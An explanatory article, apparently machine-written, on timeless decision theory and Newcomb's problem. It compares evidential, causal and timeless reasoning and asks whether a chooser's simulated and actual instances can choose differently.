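# Simulated and actual instances of a decision in timeless decision theory

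## Newcomb's problem and the predictor that runs a copy of you

Timeless decision theory (TDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), is a theory of how a person should choose, given what she believes and wants. An agent who follows it chooses as if she were fixing the output of the computation that produces her decision, everywhere that computation runs. For most everyday choices this makes no difference, because the computation runs only in her head. It matters when somebody can run it elsewhere, for instance by simulating her to forecast what she will do. The decision then occurs twice, once in the simulation and once in the world, and she may wonder whether she has one choice to make or two. Newcomb's problem is the standard setting for this puzzle.

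### The problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first discussion of it in 1969. A being called the Predictor, which has an excellent record of forecasting people's choices, sets two boxes before a chooser. Some texts, including Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, call this being Omega. The chooser may take the closed box alone ("one-boxing") or take both boxes ("two-boxing"), and she keeps the contents. The clear box holds $1,000. The contents of the closed box depend on a forecast the Predictor has already made. It put $1,000,000 in the box if it expected her to take only that one, and left it empty if it expected her to take both. She knows all of this except what the forecast was.

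| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) states several conditions that most writers leave tacit. The Predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. Nobody can change the contents once the boxes are filled, and the chooser then has ample time to think, and even to abandon the view she held when the Predictor examined her. She cares only about the money from this one game. Finally, nothing she knows about herself gives her reason to think the Predictor forecasts her choice better or worse than other people's. Without that last condition, she might work out from private knowledge what the forecast must have been, and the puzzle would disappear.

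Opinion has been split from the start, and philosophers have still reached no consensus. Benford (2010), who wrote several papers with Newcomb, recalls that Newcomb would have taken only the closed box. Nozick favoured taking both. Nozick also went through the first 148 letters that *Scientific American* readers sent about the problem, and Gardner printed the tally in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* in 1974. Of these readers, 89 would take one box, 37 would take both, and 22 proposed ways to cheat or rejected the set-up.

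### What evidential and causal decision theory compute

The two camps correspond roughly to two theories. Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), the chooser treats each act as a piece of evidence. She supposes that she will perform it, works out what she should then expect to receive, and picks the act with the highest figure. Let R be the probability that the forecast is right, whichever act she performs. Her two sums are:

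- one box: R × $1,000,000
- both boxes: $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

Neal calculates that when the Predictor's accuracy, R, is 0.9, taking one box has an expected value of $900,000 and taking both has an expected value of $101,000. Taking one box has the higher expected value for any R above 0.5005, so the Predictor needs to do only slightly better than chance. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis put the general threshold at (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the small prize divided by that of the large one. Shrinking the large prize from $1,000,000 to $10,000 raises the threshold only to 0.55.

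Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), the chooser counts only what her act would bring about. The contents of the closed box are not among its effects, since the Predictor settled them earlier. Let p be her probability, before she acts, that the million is already there. The same p goes into both sums:

- one box: p × $1,000,000
- both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

The second sum is $1,000 larger for every value of p, so she does not even need to decide what p is.

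She can reach the same conclusion without probabilities, by the *dominance argument*. If the million is in the closed box, taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If the closed box is empty, taking both gets her $1,000 instead of nothing. Either way, taking both gets her $1,000 more. A version that goes back to Nozick adds a friend who stands behind the closed box and can see into it. The friend may not speak, but the chooser knows the friend would advise taking both boxes, whatever is in the closed one.

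Dominance reasoning can mislead, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass an exam or fail it. Her argument fails because studying raises her chance of passing. Dominance reasoning holds only where the state of the world does not depend on the act, and the dispute over Newcomb's problem is largely about what "depend" means. Taking one box makes it more likely, given what the chooser believes, that the million is there, but does not cause it to be there. Defenders of CDT hold that only causal dependence undermines dominance.

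Nozick defended that view with a medical example. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also inclines its carriers towards scholarship. The son would prefer an academic career to professional baseball. Suppose he chooses baseball because this would be evidence that he lacks the gene. He gives up the career he wanted without changing who his father is. Nozick thought everyone would find this reasoning wild, and asked how one-boxers could distinguish it from their own. In the account that Gardner published, he also conceded that a clear case cannot by itself settle an unclear one, because whatever makes the second case harder might also change the right answer.

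One-boxers usually answer that people who take one box mostly go home with a million dollars, while people who take both mostly go home with a thousand. They ask why two-boxers aren't rich if two-boxing is the rational choice. The standard reply is that the Predictor has decided to reward irrational people, and that a large reward for irrationality does not make it rational. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, grants that this reply is consistent but finds it unsatisfying. Both sides agree that one-boxers tend to end up richer, but they disagree about whether that is a reason to take one box.

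### How the Predictor might make its forecast

In the calculations above, R measures only how often the Predictor's forecasts come true, regardless of how it makes them. It might use statistics on how people with similar schooling or reading habits have chosen before. If the chooser is a program, the Predictor might deduce the output from the code. Or it might run a copy of the chooser in a copy of the room and see what the copy does.

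Lewis regarded copying as the best example of a predictive process. His method was to "make a replica of me, put my replica in a replica of my predicament" and watch what it does. The replica could be a flesh-and-blood twin, a scale model, a pattern of bits in a computer, or beads on an abacus, provided that it matches the original in the respects that bear on the decision. A poor replica would still have some predictive power, which is enough for EDT and CDT to prescribe different choices because the threshold for R is low.

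Neal describes how the procedure might work with a human. The chooser first waits in an examination room, where the Predictor takes extremely detailed measurements of her brain and body. The Predictor then simulates her coming deliberation, faster than real time, and fills the boxes according to the result before she enters the second room. The simulation has to include that room too, because a pencil lead that snaps in the middle of a calculation could change a wavering person's choice. Neal suspects that only a method like this could predict human choices with an accuracy near 0.9999.

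Current technology is nowhere near able to copy a person this way, and quantum physics rules out a perfect duplicate even in principle. Whether a very good but imperfect duplicate would usually make the same choice as the original is an open empirical question. These obstacles don't apply to a program running on an ordinary digital computer in an artificial environment, since anyone with access to the computer could copy the program exactly. For human choosers, the copying Predictor remains a thought experiment, but a useful one because the method of prediction can change the verdict. Neal would take both boxes from a Predictor that uses statistics, but only one from a Predictor that simulates people's thoughts.

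A *computation* is an algorithm together with all its inputs, so its output is fixed. Addition is an algorithm, and adding 2 and 3 is a computation whose output is 5. An *instance* is one physical run of a computation, in a brain, a computer or a simulation. Two pocket calculators that each add 2 and 3 run two instances of the same computation.

When the Predictor runs a copy of the chooser, her decision has two instances. The *simulated instance* runs inside the Predictor and produces the forecast, while the *actual instance* directly determines which real boxes she takes. If the copy is exact and the simulated room looks the same as the real one, both instances have the same inputs and therefore the same output, but they affect the payoff differently. If the simulated instance one-boxes, the Predictor puts $1,000,000 into the closed box, and if the actual instance two-boxes, she gets $1,000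 on top of whatever the closed box contains.

### Binding oneself before the forecast

The chooser might also ask what she would have wanted to commit to before she stood in front of the boxes. To answer that, she needs to evaluate policies rather than acts. An *act* is a single thing she does, such as taking both boxes. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act, or a probability for each act, to every input she might receive. The *ex ante optimal policy* is the one with the highest expected payoff, judged before the problem begins.

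In the basic problem the chooser can receive only one input, the sight of a clear box and a closed one, so her policy comes down to a single number: the probability q with which she takes one box. Suppose that the Predictor runs one accurate copy, and that the copy and the chooser each randomise separately according to q. The closed box then holds the million with probability q, and she picks up the extra thousand with probability 1 − q. Her expected payoff is

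q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000.

With q = 0 she expects $1,000, with q = 1/2 she expects $500,500, and with q = 1 she expects $1,000,000. Her expected payoff rises with q, so the ex ante optimal policy is to take one box for certain. Mixing is even less attractive in Nozick's version, because his Predictor leaves the closed box empty for anyone it expects to randomise.

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider a less reliable Predictor, which fills the closed box with probability 0.75 if the agent one-boxes and 0.25 if she two-boxes. The policy of taking one box still has the higher expected payoff, $750,000 compared with $251,000 for taking both.

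If the chooser can irrevocably commit to a choice the day before the Predictor examines her, she will commit to taking one box whether she follows EDT or CDT. As Yudkowsky points out, a commitment made before the forecast is one of its causes. A CDT follower can therefore count the million as an effect of committing, and if the Predictor is reliable, she compares $1,000,000 for committing to one box with $1,000 for taking both. If she cannot commit in advance, she will take both boxes a day later, because she still judges her choice by its effects.

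Cooper and colleagues imagine a Predictor that bases its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth. No resolution she makes later can change that evidence, so under CDT she has no reason to commit to one-boxing at any point after birth, even before the forecast is made. They therefore evaluate policies as EDT does, letting the forecast vary with the policy regardless of how the two are linked.

Meacham distinguishes two ways a person might be bound to a plan. She might have an extra option, such as a contract or a device, that guarantees the plan's outcome, or she might simply have the resolve to carry it out. Resolve doesn't help a strict follower of CDT, who would abandon the plan once the boxes were full, since keeping to it would violate CDT. Some of the *Scientific American* readers hoped to profit from such a reversal by sincerely settling on one box while the Predictor was watching and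 then changing their minds at the last moment. Nozick remarked that they underestimated the Predictor.

Defenders of CDT can accept most of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they may say that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is irrational. On this account, if the two-boxer made a mistake, it was in failing to prepare properly. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004, about other puzzles, that rational people who cannot bind themselves can be exploited in some situations, and that this is not a defect in them. Meacham generalizes this into the principle that a bad result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves, and argues that we should reject that principle.

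Another response is for the chooser to act as she would have bound herself to act, without actually binding herself. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz traces a family of theories, including functional decision theory, the 2017 successor to TDT, to roughly this idea. A follower of TDT also takes one box without any contract or device, because she reasons that her choice fixes the output of a computation that the Predictor has also run.

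That justification is somewhat weaker if the Predictor runs a copy of the chooser. She earns $1,000,000 if both instances take one box, but she would earn $1,001,000, the largest sum in the table, if the simulated instance took one box and the actual instance took both. This raises the questions of whether she should treat the two choices as one decision and whether she could follow a rule that distinguishes them.

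## One computation with several instances: how timeless decision theory models a choice

The argument for treating the simulated and the actual choice as one decision starts with prediction. Suppose an observer knows everything about two machines except the answer to the sum both are about to work out. She cannot predict what either will display, but she is sure the displays will match. Yudkowsky first shows how to diagram such beliefs, then adds the chooser's own decision to the diagram.

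### Two calculators and one unknown product

*Timeless Decision Theory* describes two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune. At 5 p.m. on Tuesday, both will multiply 678 by 987 and display the result. They are too far apart for any signal to pass between them in time. You inspect both beforehand, transistor by transistor, and conclude that each will do this multiplication correctly. You don't work out the product yourself, but someone trustworthy tells you that it is either 669186 or 669168, and you give each number a probability of one half.

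Yudkowsky describes which bets you should then accept. You might pay $1 for a bet that pays $10 if the Mongolian calculator shows 669186, and the same for one that pays $10 if the Neptunian calculator shows 669168. But you would not pay even 10 cents for a bet that pays $100 if both happen, because the two displays cannot differ. You would gladly pay $2 for a bet that pays $2.10 if at least one happens, since one of them must.

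Someone who treated the displays as independent would get the last two bets wrong. She would put the chance of both events at 1/4 and value the $100 bet at $25. She would put the chance of at least one at 3/4 and value the $2.10 bet at about $1.58, so she would turn down a certain profit of ten cents.

The bets create a difficulty for *causal diagrams*, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Under the computer scientist Judea Pearl's rules for these diagrams, if two variables are correlated and neither causes the other, they must have a common cause, and the correlation must vanish once you know everything about the causes they share. Yudkowsky gives an example in which he rolls a die, seals the result in two envelopes, and sends one to Mongolia and one to Neptune. In each place, a colleague rolls another die and adds the result to the number in the envelope. If you don't know that number,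 you can infer from a total of 10 in Mongolia that the total on Neptune is at least 5. Once you know it, learning one total no longer helps you predict the other.

The calculators do not fit this pattern. Their obvious common cause is the factory that built them, but you have already inspected everything the factory put into them, and you still expect the displays to match. A diagram with only the factory at the top would make the displays independent and lead you to bet wrongly. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the unknown product, with an arrow to each display. This is a *logical node*, a variable that stands for the output of a computation and affects every instance of that computation. You cannot observe it directly, but if you do the multiplication on a third calculator, you learn its value and can predict both displays. Any remaining doubt about one display, such as whether stray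 radiation will hit its circuits, is then independent of doubt about the other.

Yudkowsky argues that a probability measures what a person doesn't know, so a person can assign probabilities to the value of 678 × 987 even though it is fixed. To statisticians who would object that a fixed number has no probability, he offers a choice of two gambles. In one, the objector is shot if the product is 669186. In the other, the objector is shot unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. A sensible person who cannot calculate the product will take the first gamble, thereby treating the unknown product much like a coin toss.

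Yudkowsky claims that uncertainty about a computation follows the same rules as uncertainty about a cause, so a diagram with a logical node predicts well. He does not claim that numbers physically move matter. The node is needed only because people cannot work out everything that follows from what they already know. Anyone who could do so would know the product as soon as she had inspected the machines.

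The node has to represent a computation, meaning an algorithm with fixed inputs, rather than the algorithm in general. If it represented multiplication in general, it would cover calculators with different inputs, which have no reason to give the same answer.

### Andy and his copy

Yudkowsky next gives the agent's own decision a logical node. Decisions have causes, although decision theorists often draw acts as if they had none. He points out that people predict one another's decisions all the time, and that passers-by are more likely to pick up a $50 bill than a $1 bill. Medical researchers assign patients to treatments by a coin toss because a doctor's own choices would depend on what the doctor had noticed about the patients. A decision therefore belongs in the diagram along with its causes, and if the same decision computation runs in two places, the diagram needs a node for its output.

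The example agent, Andy, has a mind that runs on hardware others can copy. He may be a human whose brain has been transferred to a computer, or a member of another species. His surroundings can also be reproduced. His brain uses pseudo-random numbers in place of a human brain's random thermal noise, and a copy would reproduce these numbers exactly.

Andy arrives at 7 a.m., and the experimenters immediately copy him and his environment. They run the copy and play it a recording, which says that they have already filled the closed box or left it empty and asks for a choice. They then fill the box or leave it empty according to the copy's choice. The original Andy hears the same recording and chooses at 8 a.m. by pressing a button. This ends the experiment, and the money from the boxes he took appears in his bank account. The announcement is true when Andy hears it but not yet true when the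 copy does, and the listener can't tell from the recording whether he is Andy or the copy.

The experimenters still finish with the box before Andy chooses, which is the fact two-boxers rely on. But unless the hardware fails, their forecast must match his choice, just as the Neptunian and Mongolian calculators must give the same answer.

In the diagram, Andy's state at 7 a.m., which corresponds to the calculator factory, has arrows to the copy's choice and to Andy's own choice at 8 a.m. The logical node, which stands for the output of Andy's decision computation, also has an arrow to each choice. The copy's choice has an arrow to the contents of the closed box, but the 8 a.m. choice does not. The contents of the box and the 8 a.m. choice together determine how much Andy receives.

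An outside observer can use the diagram without knowing what Andy will do. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that he will take one box, she should think there is a 60% chance that the million is there. Andy can use it the same way to make a rough guess about himself beforehand. The diagram gives only probabilities in both cases, and *Timeless Decision Theory* states that a person may accept such diagrams and still reject the rule for choosing that Yudkowsky builds on them.

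### The rule and the formula

Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), a blog post that preceded the longer paper, gives the rule in one sentence. It begins "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement", and adds that this includes the output of every other instance and simulation. The post also gives a formula. With single letters in place of some of its words, the chooser should pick the act A for which this sum is largest:

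Σ<sub>O</sub> U(O) × P(C yields A □→ O | K)

- A is an act open to her, here "one box" or "both boxes".
- O is a possible outcome, and Σ<sub>O</sub> means that she adds up the terms for all the outcomes.
- U(O) is the utility of the outcome, or how much she values it. Here it is the number of dollars.
- C is the computation that produces her decision. In TDT this is the evaluation of the formula itself, so the formula refers to its own result.
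- □→ means "if the first thing were so, the second would be so".
- K is everything else she knows about the world, including the state from which C starts.
- P(… | K) is a probability, given K.

She can't use the formula until she knows how to evaluate the symbol □→, which means working out what would happen if C had some other output. Yudkowsky borrows a procedure for this from Pearl. She picks a node in the diagram and sets its value. She cuts the arrows that lead into the node, so that she infers nothing new about its causes, and keeps the arrows that lead out, so that everything downstream takes the value it would then have. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009) describes CDT as making this cut at the agent's physical act and TDT as making it at the logical node.

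Suppose Andy follows TDT and sets the logical node to "one box". His choice and the copy's both depend on the node, so the copy would have taken one box, the experimenters would have put the million in the closed box, and Andy would leave the clear box behind. He receives $1,000,000 with probability 1. If he sets the node to "both boxes", the copy would have taken both, the closed box would be empty, and he receives $1,000 with probability 1. The other two sums, $1,001,000 and nothing, have probability 0 in both calculations because each requires Andy and the copy to choose differently. Andy takes one box because that choice gives him more money.

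The table compares this with the other two theories, where p is the probability Andy gives, before he acts, to the million being there.

| | What Andy supposes | What he holds fixed | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | He learns which act he performs | Nothing that the act is evidence about | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| CDT | A different choice at 8 a.m. | The copy's choice and the closed box | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
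| TDT | A different output of his computation | His state at 7 a.m. | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

EDT and TDT give the same figures here, so Yudkowsky distinguishes them with a variant of Nozick's medical example. A gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also makes them want to chew gum, but chewing gum protects against abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew die of abscesses, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewers still die more often overall than non-chewers, because they are more likely to have the gene. A follower of EDT who goes by the overall figures will therefore avoid gum, although some defenders of EDT argue that she would learn about her gene from her craving and then choose to chew.

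A follower of TDT chews the gum. The gene may influence which computation a person runs, but it does not affect a given computation's output, so in the diagram the gene is not downstream of the logical node. She therefore keeps her probability of having the gene fixed while she compares the acts. If that probability is one half, her risk of death is 48.5% with gum and 55% without. Nozick had asked one-boxers how their reasoning differed from that of a man who gives up the career he wants because wanting it suggests he has a bad gene. Yudkowsky answers that the Predictor's forecast depends on the output of the chooser's computation and the gene does not. This answer assumes that the chooser knows the starting state of her computation, including her own desires. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* acknowledges that the theory as formulated does not cover people who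 cannot observe their own desires.

Yudkowsky denies that Andy's decision reaches back and changes what is in the box. He discusses a version of the problem by Gardner in which the box contains a slip of paper with a large whole number on it. The chooser wins the million if the number is prime, and the Predictor picked a prime only if it expected her to take one box. Yudkowsky accepts that no act of will can turn a composite number into a prime, but adds that nobody can change her own decision in that sense either, since a fixed computation has only one output. He prefers to say that a decision *determines* an outcome, not that it *changes* one. By this usage, Andy's decision determines what is in the box, because the experimenters filled it according to the output of the same computation.

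### Does the cut assume the answer?

*Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* argues that the rules for causal diagrams require a shared logical node even before any question of choice arises. Its example is another pair of calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, that will both multiply 123 by 456. Anyone who sees 56,088 on the first will expect it on the second, even if she inspected both thoroughly before they left Earth. A shared node is also required for an agent who has read both her own program and the Predictor's and still doesn't know what she will do. The paper offers this argument in reply to the criticism that Yudkowsky built in the answer he wanted, since one-boxing comes out ahead if altering the logical node alters the copy's choice along with Andy's. Yudkowsky invites critics to produce a different diagram that fits the same facts.

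That defends the diagram well but the cut less well, because a causal theorist can draw the same diagram, including the logical node, and still cut at the 8 a.m. choice. He would then predict other people's games correctly and take both boxes in his own. Yudkowsky therefore needs further reasons for cutting at the logical node, and *Timeless Decision Theory* offers four. An agent who imagines alternatives this way sees no contradiction in them, uses the same diagram for herself as for other people, can test her predictions by trying the act, and earns more.

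### The contradiction in the causal theorist's reasoning

Yudkowsky illustrates the contradiction with a causal theorist named Bob. Bob has watched the Predictor play a thousand games without an error, and whenever a player takes only the closed box, Bob correctly predicts that it holds a million. When his own turn comes, he reasons that the Predictor has already made its move and knows he is a causal theorist. He concludes that the box is empty and that he would get nothing if he took it alone.

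This reasoning requires imagining a world in which Andy takes one box at 8 a.m. although his copy, which ran the same computation on the same inputs, took both. Yudkowsky compares this to imagining that 678 × 987 is 669186 in one place and 669168 in another. He accepts that people can reason sensibly about mathematical falsehoods as long as they don't know them to be false. For example, before Fermat's Last Theorem was proved, mathematicians could ask what would follow if it were false. This exception doesn't cover Bob, because he already knows that the two runs must agree when he imagines them disagreeing.

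Yudkowsky acknowledges that a follower of TDT imagines impossible things too. Her computation has only one output, so when she pictures what would happen if it had the other, she pictures a world that could not exist. He therefore claims only that she does not yet know her imagined world is impossible, whereas Bob knows that his is. He argues that even if she has a good idea of what she will decide, she does not know it as a matter of logic while there is any chance that further thought will change her mind.

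This makes the difference between them depend on what each happens to know, so it is smaller than the original charge suggested. Bob can also remove the contradiction of one computation having two outputs. He can suppose that both runs output "both boxes" and that something then interferes between his decision and the button. But then he is asking what would happen if his hand did something he had not decided to do, and it isn't clear why the answer should guide his decision.

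### One diagram for everybody

Bob predicts other players' choices with a diagram in which those choices have causes, but he deletes the causes of his own choice when he considers what to do. Yudkowsky asks why Bob should be a special case. A causal theorist can answer that experimenters do the same thing. A researcher who wets a pavement to see whether it becomes slippery ignores the usual connection between rain and wet pavements.

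That procedure is sound only if the intervention is independent of the other causes in the diagram, which is why medical researchers assign treatments by coin toss. Bob's choice does not meet this condition because the Predictor examined him. Suppose the Predictor has filled the box in 63 of 100 earlier games. If Bob deliberates without a view about what he will do, he may believe that taking both boxes gives him a 63% chance of $1,001,000.

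Yudkowsky adds a third button to show how such a belief could lose Bob money. Pressing it takes both boxes and also bets $100 that the closed box is full, at odds that return $500. Bob expects the bet to gain him 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215. But because he is a two-boxer, the box is empty and he loses the $100. He would avoid the third button only if he already knew that he would take both boxes.

The follower of TDT also makes a cut, and only when she deliberates, not when she predicts others. Her cut does less damage because her background knowledge K already includes the starting state of the computation, so learning about the causes upstream of the logical node would give her no more information about its output. Cutting there does not lead her to a false belief about the box. The argument therefore counts against a causal theorist who forgets that he is predictable, but it has less force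 against one who remembers, because he can correctly believe that the closed box is empty and take both boxes for that reason.

### Trying the other act

Yudkowsky next proposes an experiment in which the causal theorist takes one box, just once, out of curiosity. A follower of CDT calculates that he will find nothing, while a follower of TDT calculates that he will find a million dollars. In Andy's case, the copy would become curious at the same point and also take one box, so the million would be there. To predict this result, the causal theorist has to revise his figures for that one round. He now expects $1,000,000 from one box and $1,001,000 from both, instead of nothing and $1,000. A follower of TDT can try either act without changing the predictions she used in deliberation.

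The causal theorist proposes a different experiment, in which an outside force unknown to the Predictor changes which button is pressed. If he was about to take both boxes and the force presses the button for one, he will get nothing, as he calculated. If a follower of TDT was about to take one box and the force presses the button for both, she will get $1,001,000 and see that taking both boxes is better than taking one.

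Each side is right about what its own experiment would show. The curious player changes his decision, and the copy's decision with it, while the outside force changes only the act. Choosing between the experiments therefore requires settling the original dispute, which is whether "what would happen if I took one box" refers to a different decision or only to a different movement of the hand. Yudkowsky concedes that all three theories are "eternally unfalsifiable" in this respect. Followers of each can correctly predict the result of the act they perform, and the theories differ over acts that nobody performs. The curiosity test does show that under TDT an agent deliberates with the same predictions she would use for a player who really decided otherwise. That feature is attractive, but a causal theorist may think it is the wrong feature to look for in a decision theory.

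### Earning more

The remaining argument is that followers of TDT leave with a million and followers of CDT with a thousand. Two-boxers reply that the Predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky tries to answer this objection by specifying the problems on which his agents do better. He calls a problem *decision-determined* if the payoff, or the probability of each payoff, depends only on what sort of decision the agent makes, and in the same way for everyone. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined because the Predictor pays anyone who takes one box, whatever their reasons, but a problem that gave a prize for believing a particular theory would not be.

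By definition, an agent who knows how decisions lead to payoffs in such a problem, and makes the decision with the highest expected payoff, cannot do worse than any other agent. Yudkowsky also describes a narrower class, *action-determined* problems, in which everything that depends on the decision comes after the physical act. Agents who follow CDT do as well as any others on these problems. TDT is meant to match CDT on this narrower class and do better on the wider one.

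Another of Yudkowsky's examples shows a causal theorist losing money by her own reckoning. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the Predictor will wait and fill the box according to her actual choice, and a 90% chance that it will fill the box beforehand as usual. If she doesn't know which will happen, she takes one box, since a 10% chance of causing a million-dollar gain is worth far more than $1,000. The Predictor foresees this, and she receives $1,000,000 either way. Before the Predictor moves, a friend offers to tell her which it will be. If she hears that the box will be filled beforehand, she will take both boxes and get only $1,000. Her expected payoff with the information is therefore 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000, or $100,900, so she should pay up to $899,100 not to hear a true statement. He regards this as a terrible sign in a decision theory. The example is harder to dismiss than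 the bare comparison of winnings because the causal theorist agrees with every figure in it.

TDT can lose on problems outside the decision-determined class. A reader of *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* described a contest in which a person submits a program to play a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma against programs that follow TDT. Two cooperators get 5 each, and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. The TDT programs have the submitted program's code, but when one of them plays, it has an even chance of facing the submission or another TDT program.

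If the person submits a program that follows CDT, it will defect. A TDT opponent calculates that cooperating will earn 5 against another TDT program and 0 against the submission, for an average of 2.5. Defecting will earn only 1, since the other TDT program would defect too. The opponent therefore cooperates, and the CDT program collects 6, whereas a TDT submission would have collected 5. Yudkowsky replied that the contest falls outside his class of problems, because the opponents respond to how the submitted program reaches its decision as well as to the decision itself. He is right, but his reply also shows how much the claim that TDT earns more depends on the choice of class. *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* raises the related worry that even someone with an agent's full source code is unlikely to know exactly what the agent is observing. Situations that call for TDT may therefore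 be rare, and other considerations could matter more in deciding which procedure is best.

### What Yudkowsky left unfinished

*Timeless Decision Theory* describes the decision procedure only in words. Yudkowsky put off the formal statement because he wanted to add further steps, related to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's idea that a good decision should still look good once the agent has made it, but the paper ends without them. It also doesn't explain how to assign probabilities to the outputs of computations nobody has run, for which Yudkowsky writes that "ask a human mathematician" will do for the moment.

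He also gives no general method for drawing the diagram, though someone must decide which facts lie downstream of the logical node before applying the formula. In a philosophical puzzle the story supplies the diagram, but *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists several things he could not yet represent properly, including computations that depend on other computations and computations that reason about others without simulating them.

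Gary Drescher's *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010) describes a case in which that gap leads to the wrong choice. The chooser can see the million in the box. She knows that it is there only if exactly one of two statements is true: that she takes a single box when she sees the million, and that a certain remote digit of pi is zero. She cannot compute the digit and gives the second statement a probability of 0.1.

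Suppose she makes the mistake of treating every mathematical fact she could infer from her output, including the digit of pi, as depending on that output. She can see the million, so she infers that the digit is zero if she takes both boxes and is not zero if she takes one. She concludes that she keeps the million either way and may as well take the extra thousand. But the Predictor foresees this choice, so people who reason this way find the million only when the digit is zero, which happens one time in ten. People who would take one box find it nine times in ten.

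Yudkowsky acknowledged that this part of the theory was incomplete and suggested two repairs. One was to work out which mathematical facts make others true, so that a diagram could have arrows between them. The other, which he preferred, was to distinguish facts the chooser learns by looking from facts she learns by reasoning. She knows only from looking at the box that exactly one of the statements is true. Her diagram should therefore place seeing the million downstream of both her decision and the digit, so that changing the decision would change what is in the box but not pi. Drescher doubted that this distinction could be drawn clearly. If a reliable program proves a theorem and the chooser reads the result on a screen, it is hard to say whether she learned it by reasoning or by looking.

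## Can a rule say one thing for the simulation and another for the real chooser?

In Newcomb's problem, a chooser gets the largest prize if her simulated instance takes one box and her actual instance takes both. The rule "take one box if simulated, and both if real" is appealing because it calls for this combination. The table shows the chooser's payoff for each pair of choices.

| Simulated instance | Actual instance | Closed box | She receives |
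|---|---|---|---|
| one box | one box | full | $1,000,000 |
| one box | both boxes | full | $1,001,000 |
| both boxes | one box | empty | $0 |
| both boxes | both boxes | empty | $1,000 |

If she could set the two choices separately, she would pick the second row and earn $1,000 more than a one-boxer.

### Why the choices must match

Three premises together rule out the second row:

1. A policy assigns acts to inputs.
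2. Both instances receive the same input.
3. The computation is deterministic, so the same input always leads to the same act.

*Towards a New Decision Theory*, a blog post, describes a decision from the position of a program that has its own source code, S, and a string of bits, X, which holds all its memories and sensory data. The program must produce an output, Y, from S and X. Anything the chooser could use to work out whether she is simulated has to be in S or X. Her copy has the same S and the same X, because it shares her memories and the simulated room looks just like the real one. If S and X fix Y, the two instances make the same choice. That leaves only the first and last rows of the table, and the first pays more.

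The tempting rule makes her act depend on where her computation is running, which is not part of X. To follow the rule, she needs a function that works out from S and X whether she is simulated, so that she can take one box if she is and both if she isn't. But the function has the same S and X in both places, so it returns the same answer in both and is wrong in one of them. If the answer is yes, both instances take one box and she gets $1,000,000, as any one-boxer would. If the answer is no, both instances take both boxes and she gets $1,000. A chooser who adopts the rule and feels sure that she is real therefore ends up $999,000 worse off than a one-boxer.

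An accomplice who knows which instance is real could bring about the second row by altering the chooser's program after the Predictor has copied it, so that she takes both boxes. The two instances would then run different computations. For the chooser to bring about the second row herself, at least one of the three premises has to fail.

### Coloured walls

*Timeless Decision Theory* describes a case in which the real Andy is in a room with green walls and the simulated Andy is in a room with blue ones. Yudkowsky would still expect both to make the same choice, because the colour of the walls is no reason to take one box or two. The Predictor might run a million simulations of Andy in rooms of every colour except green. If 999 in every 1,000 of these Andys take one box, it can predict with 99.9% confidence that the Andy in the green room will too.

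Yudkowsky adds that the colours don't change Andy's choice even if he knows that they matter somehow. Whether the room is red or blue, Andy thinks that he had better take its colour into account, and then takes one box. Strictly speaking, the Andys in red and blue rooms run different computations, since their inputs differ, but the difference gives them no reason to choose differently.

All this assumes that Andy does not know which colour marks the real room. Suppose he knows that the real room is green and the simulated rooms are not. He can then follow the policy "both boxes in a green room, one box in any other", because the colour is part of his input. The simulated Andys take one box, the Predictor fills the closed box, and the real Andy leaves with $1,001,000. The Predictor is wrong because it used what Andy does in rooms that are not green to predict what he would do in a green one.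 A problem that stipulates a reliable Predictor therefore rules out this case. To stay reliable, the Predictor would have to simulate a green room or keep Andy from learning what green means.

Knowing that the rooms differ is not enough for Andy. Suppose he knows that one room is green and the other blue, and that a fair coin toss determined the real room's colour. If he takes both boxes in a green room and one box in a blue room, he has an even chance of getting $1,001,000 or nothing. His expected payoff is $500,500, about half what he would get by taking one box whatever the colour.

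### How reliable a sign must be

Between knowing for certain which room is real and having no idea, there are signs that are right most of the time. Suppose each room has a lamp that lights up with the word "simulated" or the word "real", and that the lamp is right with probability q in either room. The chooser knows this. She now has two possible inputs and two acts for each, which gives her four policies that do not involve randomising:

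| Policy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| One box, whatever the lamp shows | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes, whatever the lamp shows | $1,000 |
| One box on "simulated", both on "real" | q × $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes on "simulated", one on "real" | (1 − q) × $1,001,000 |

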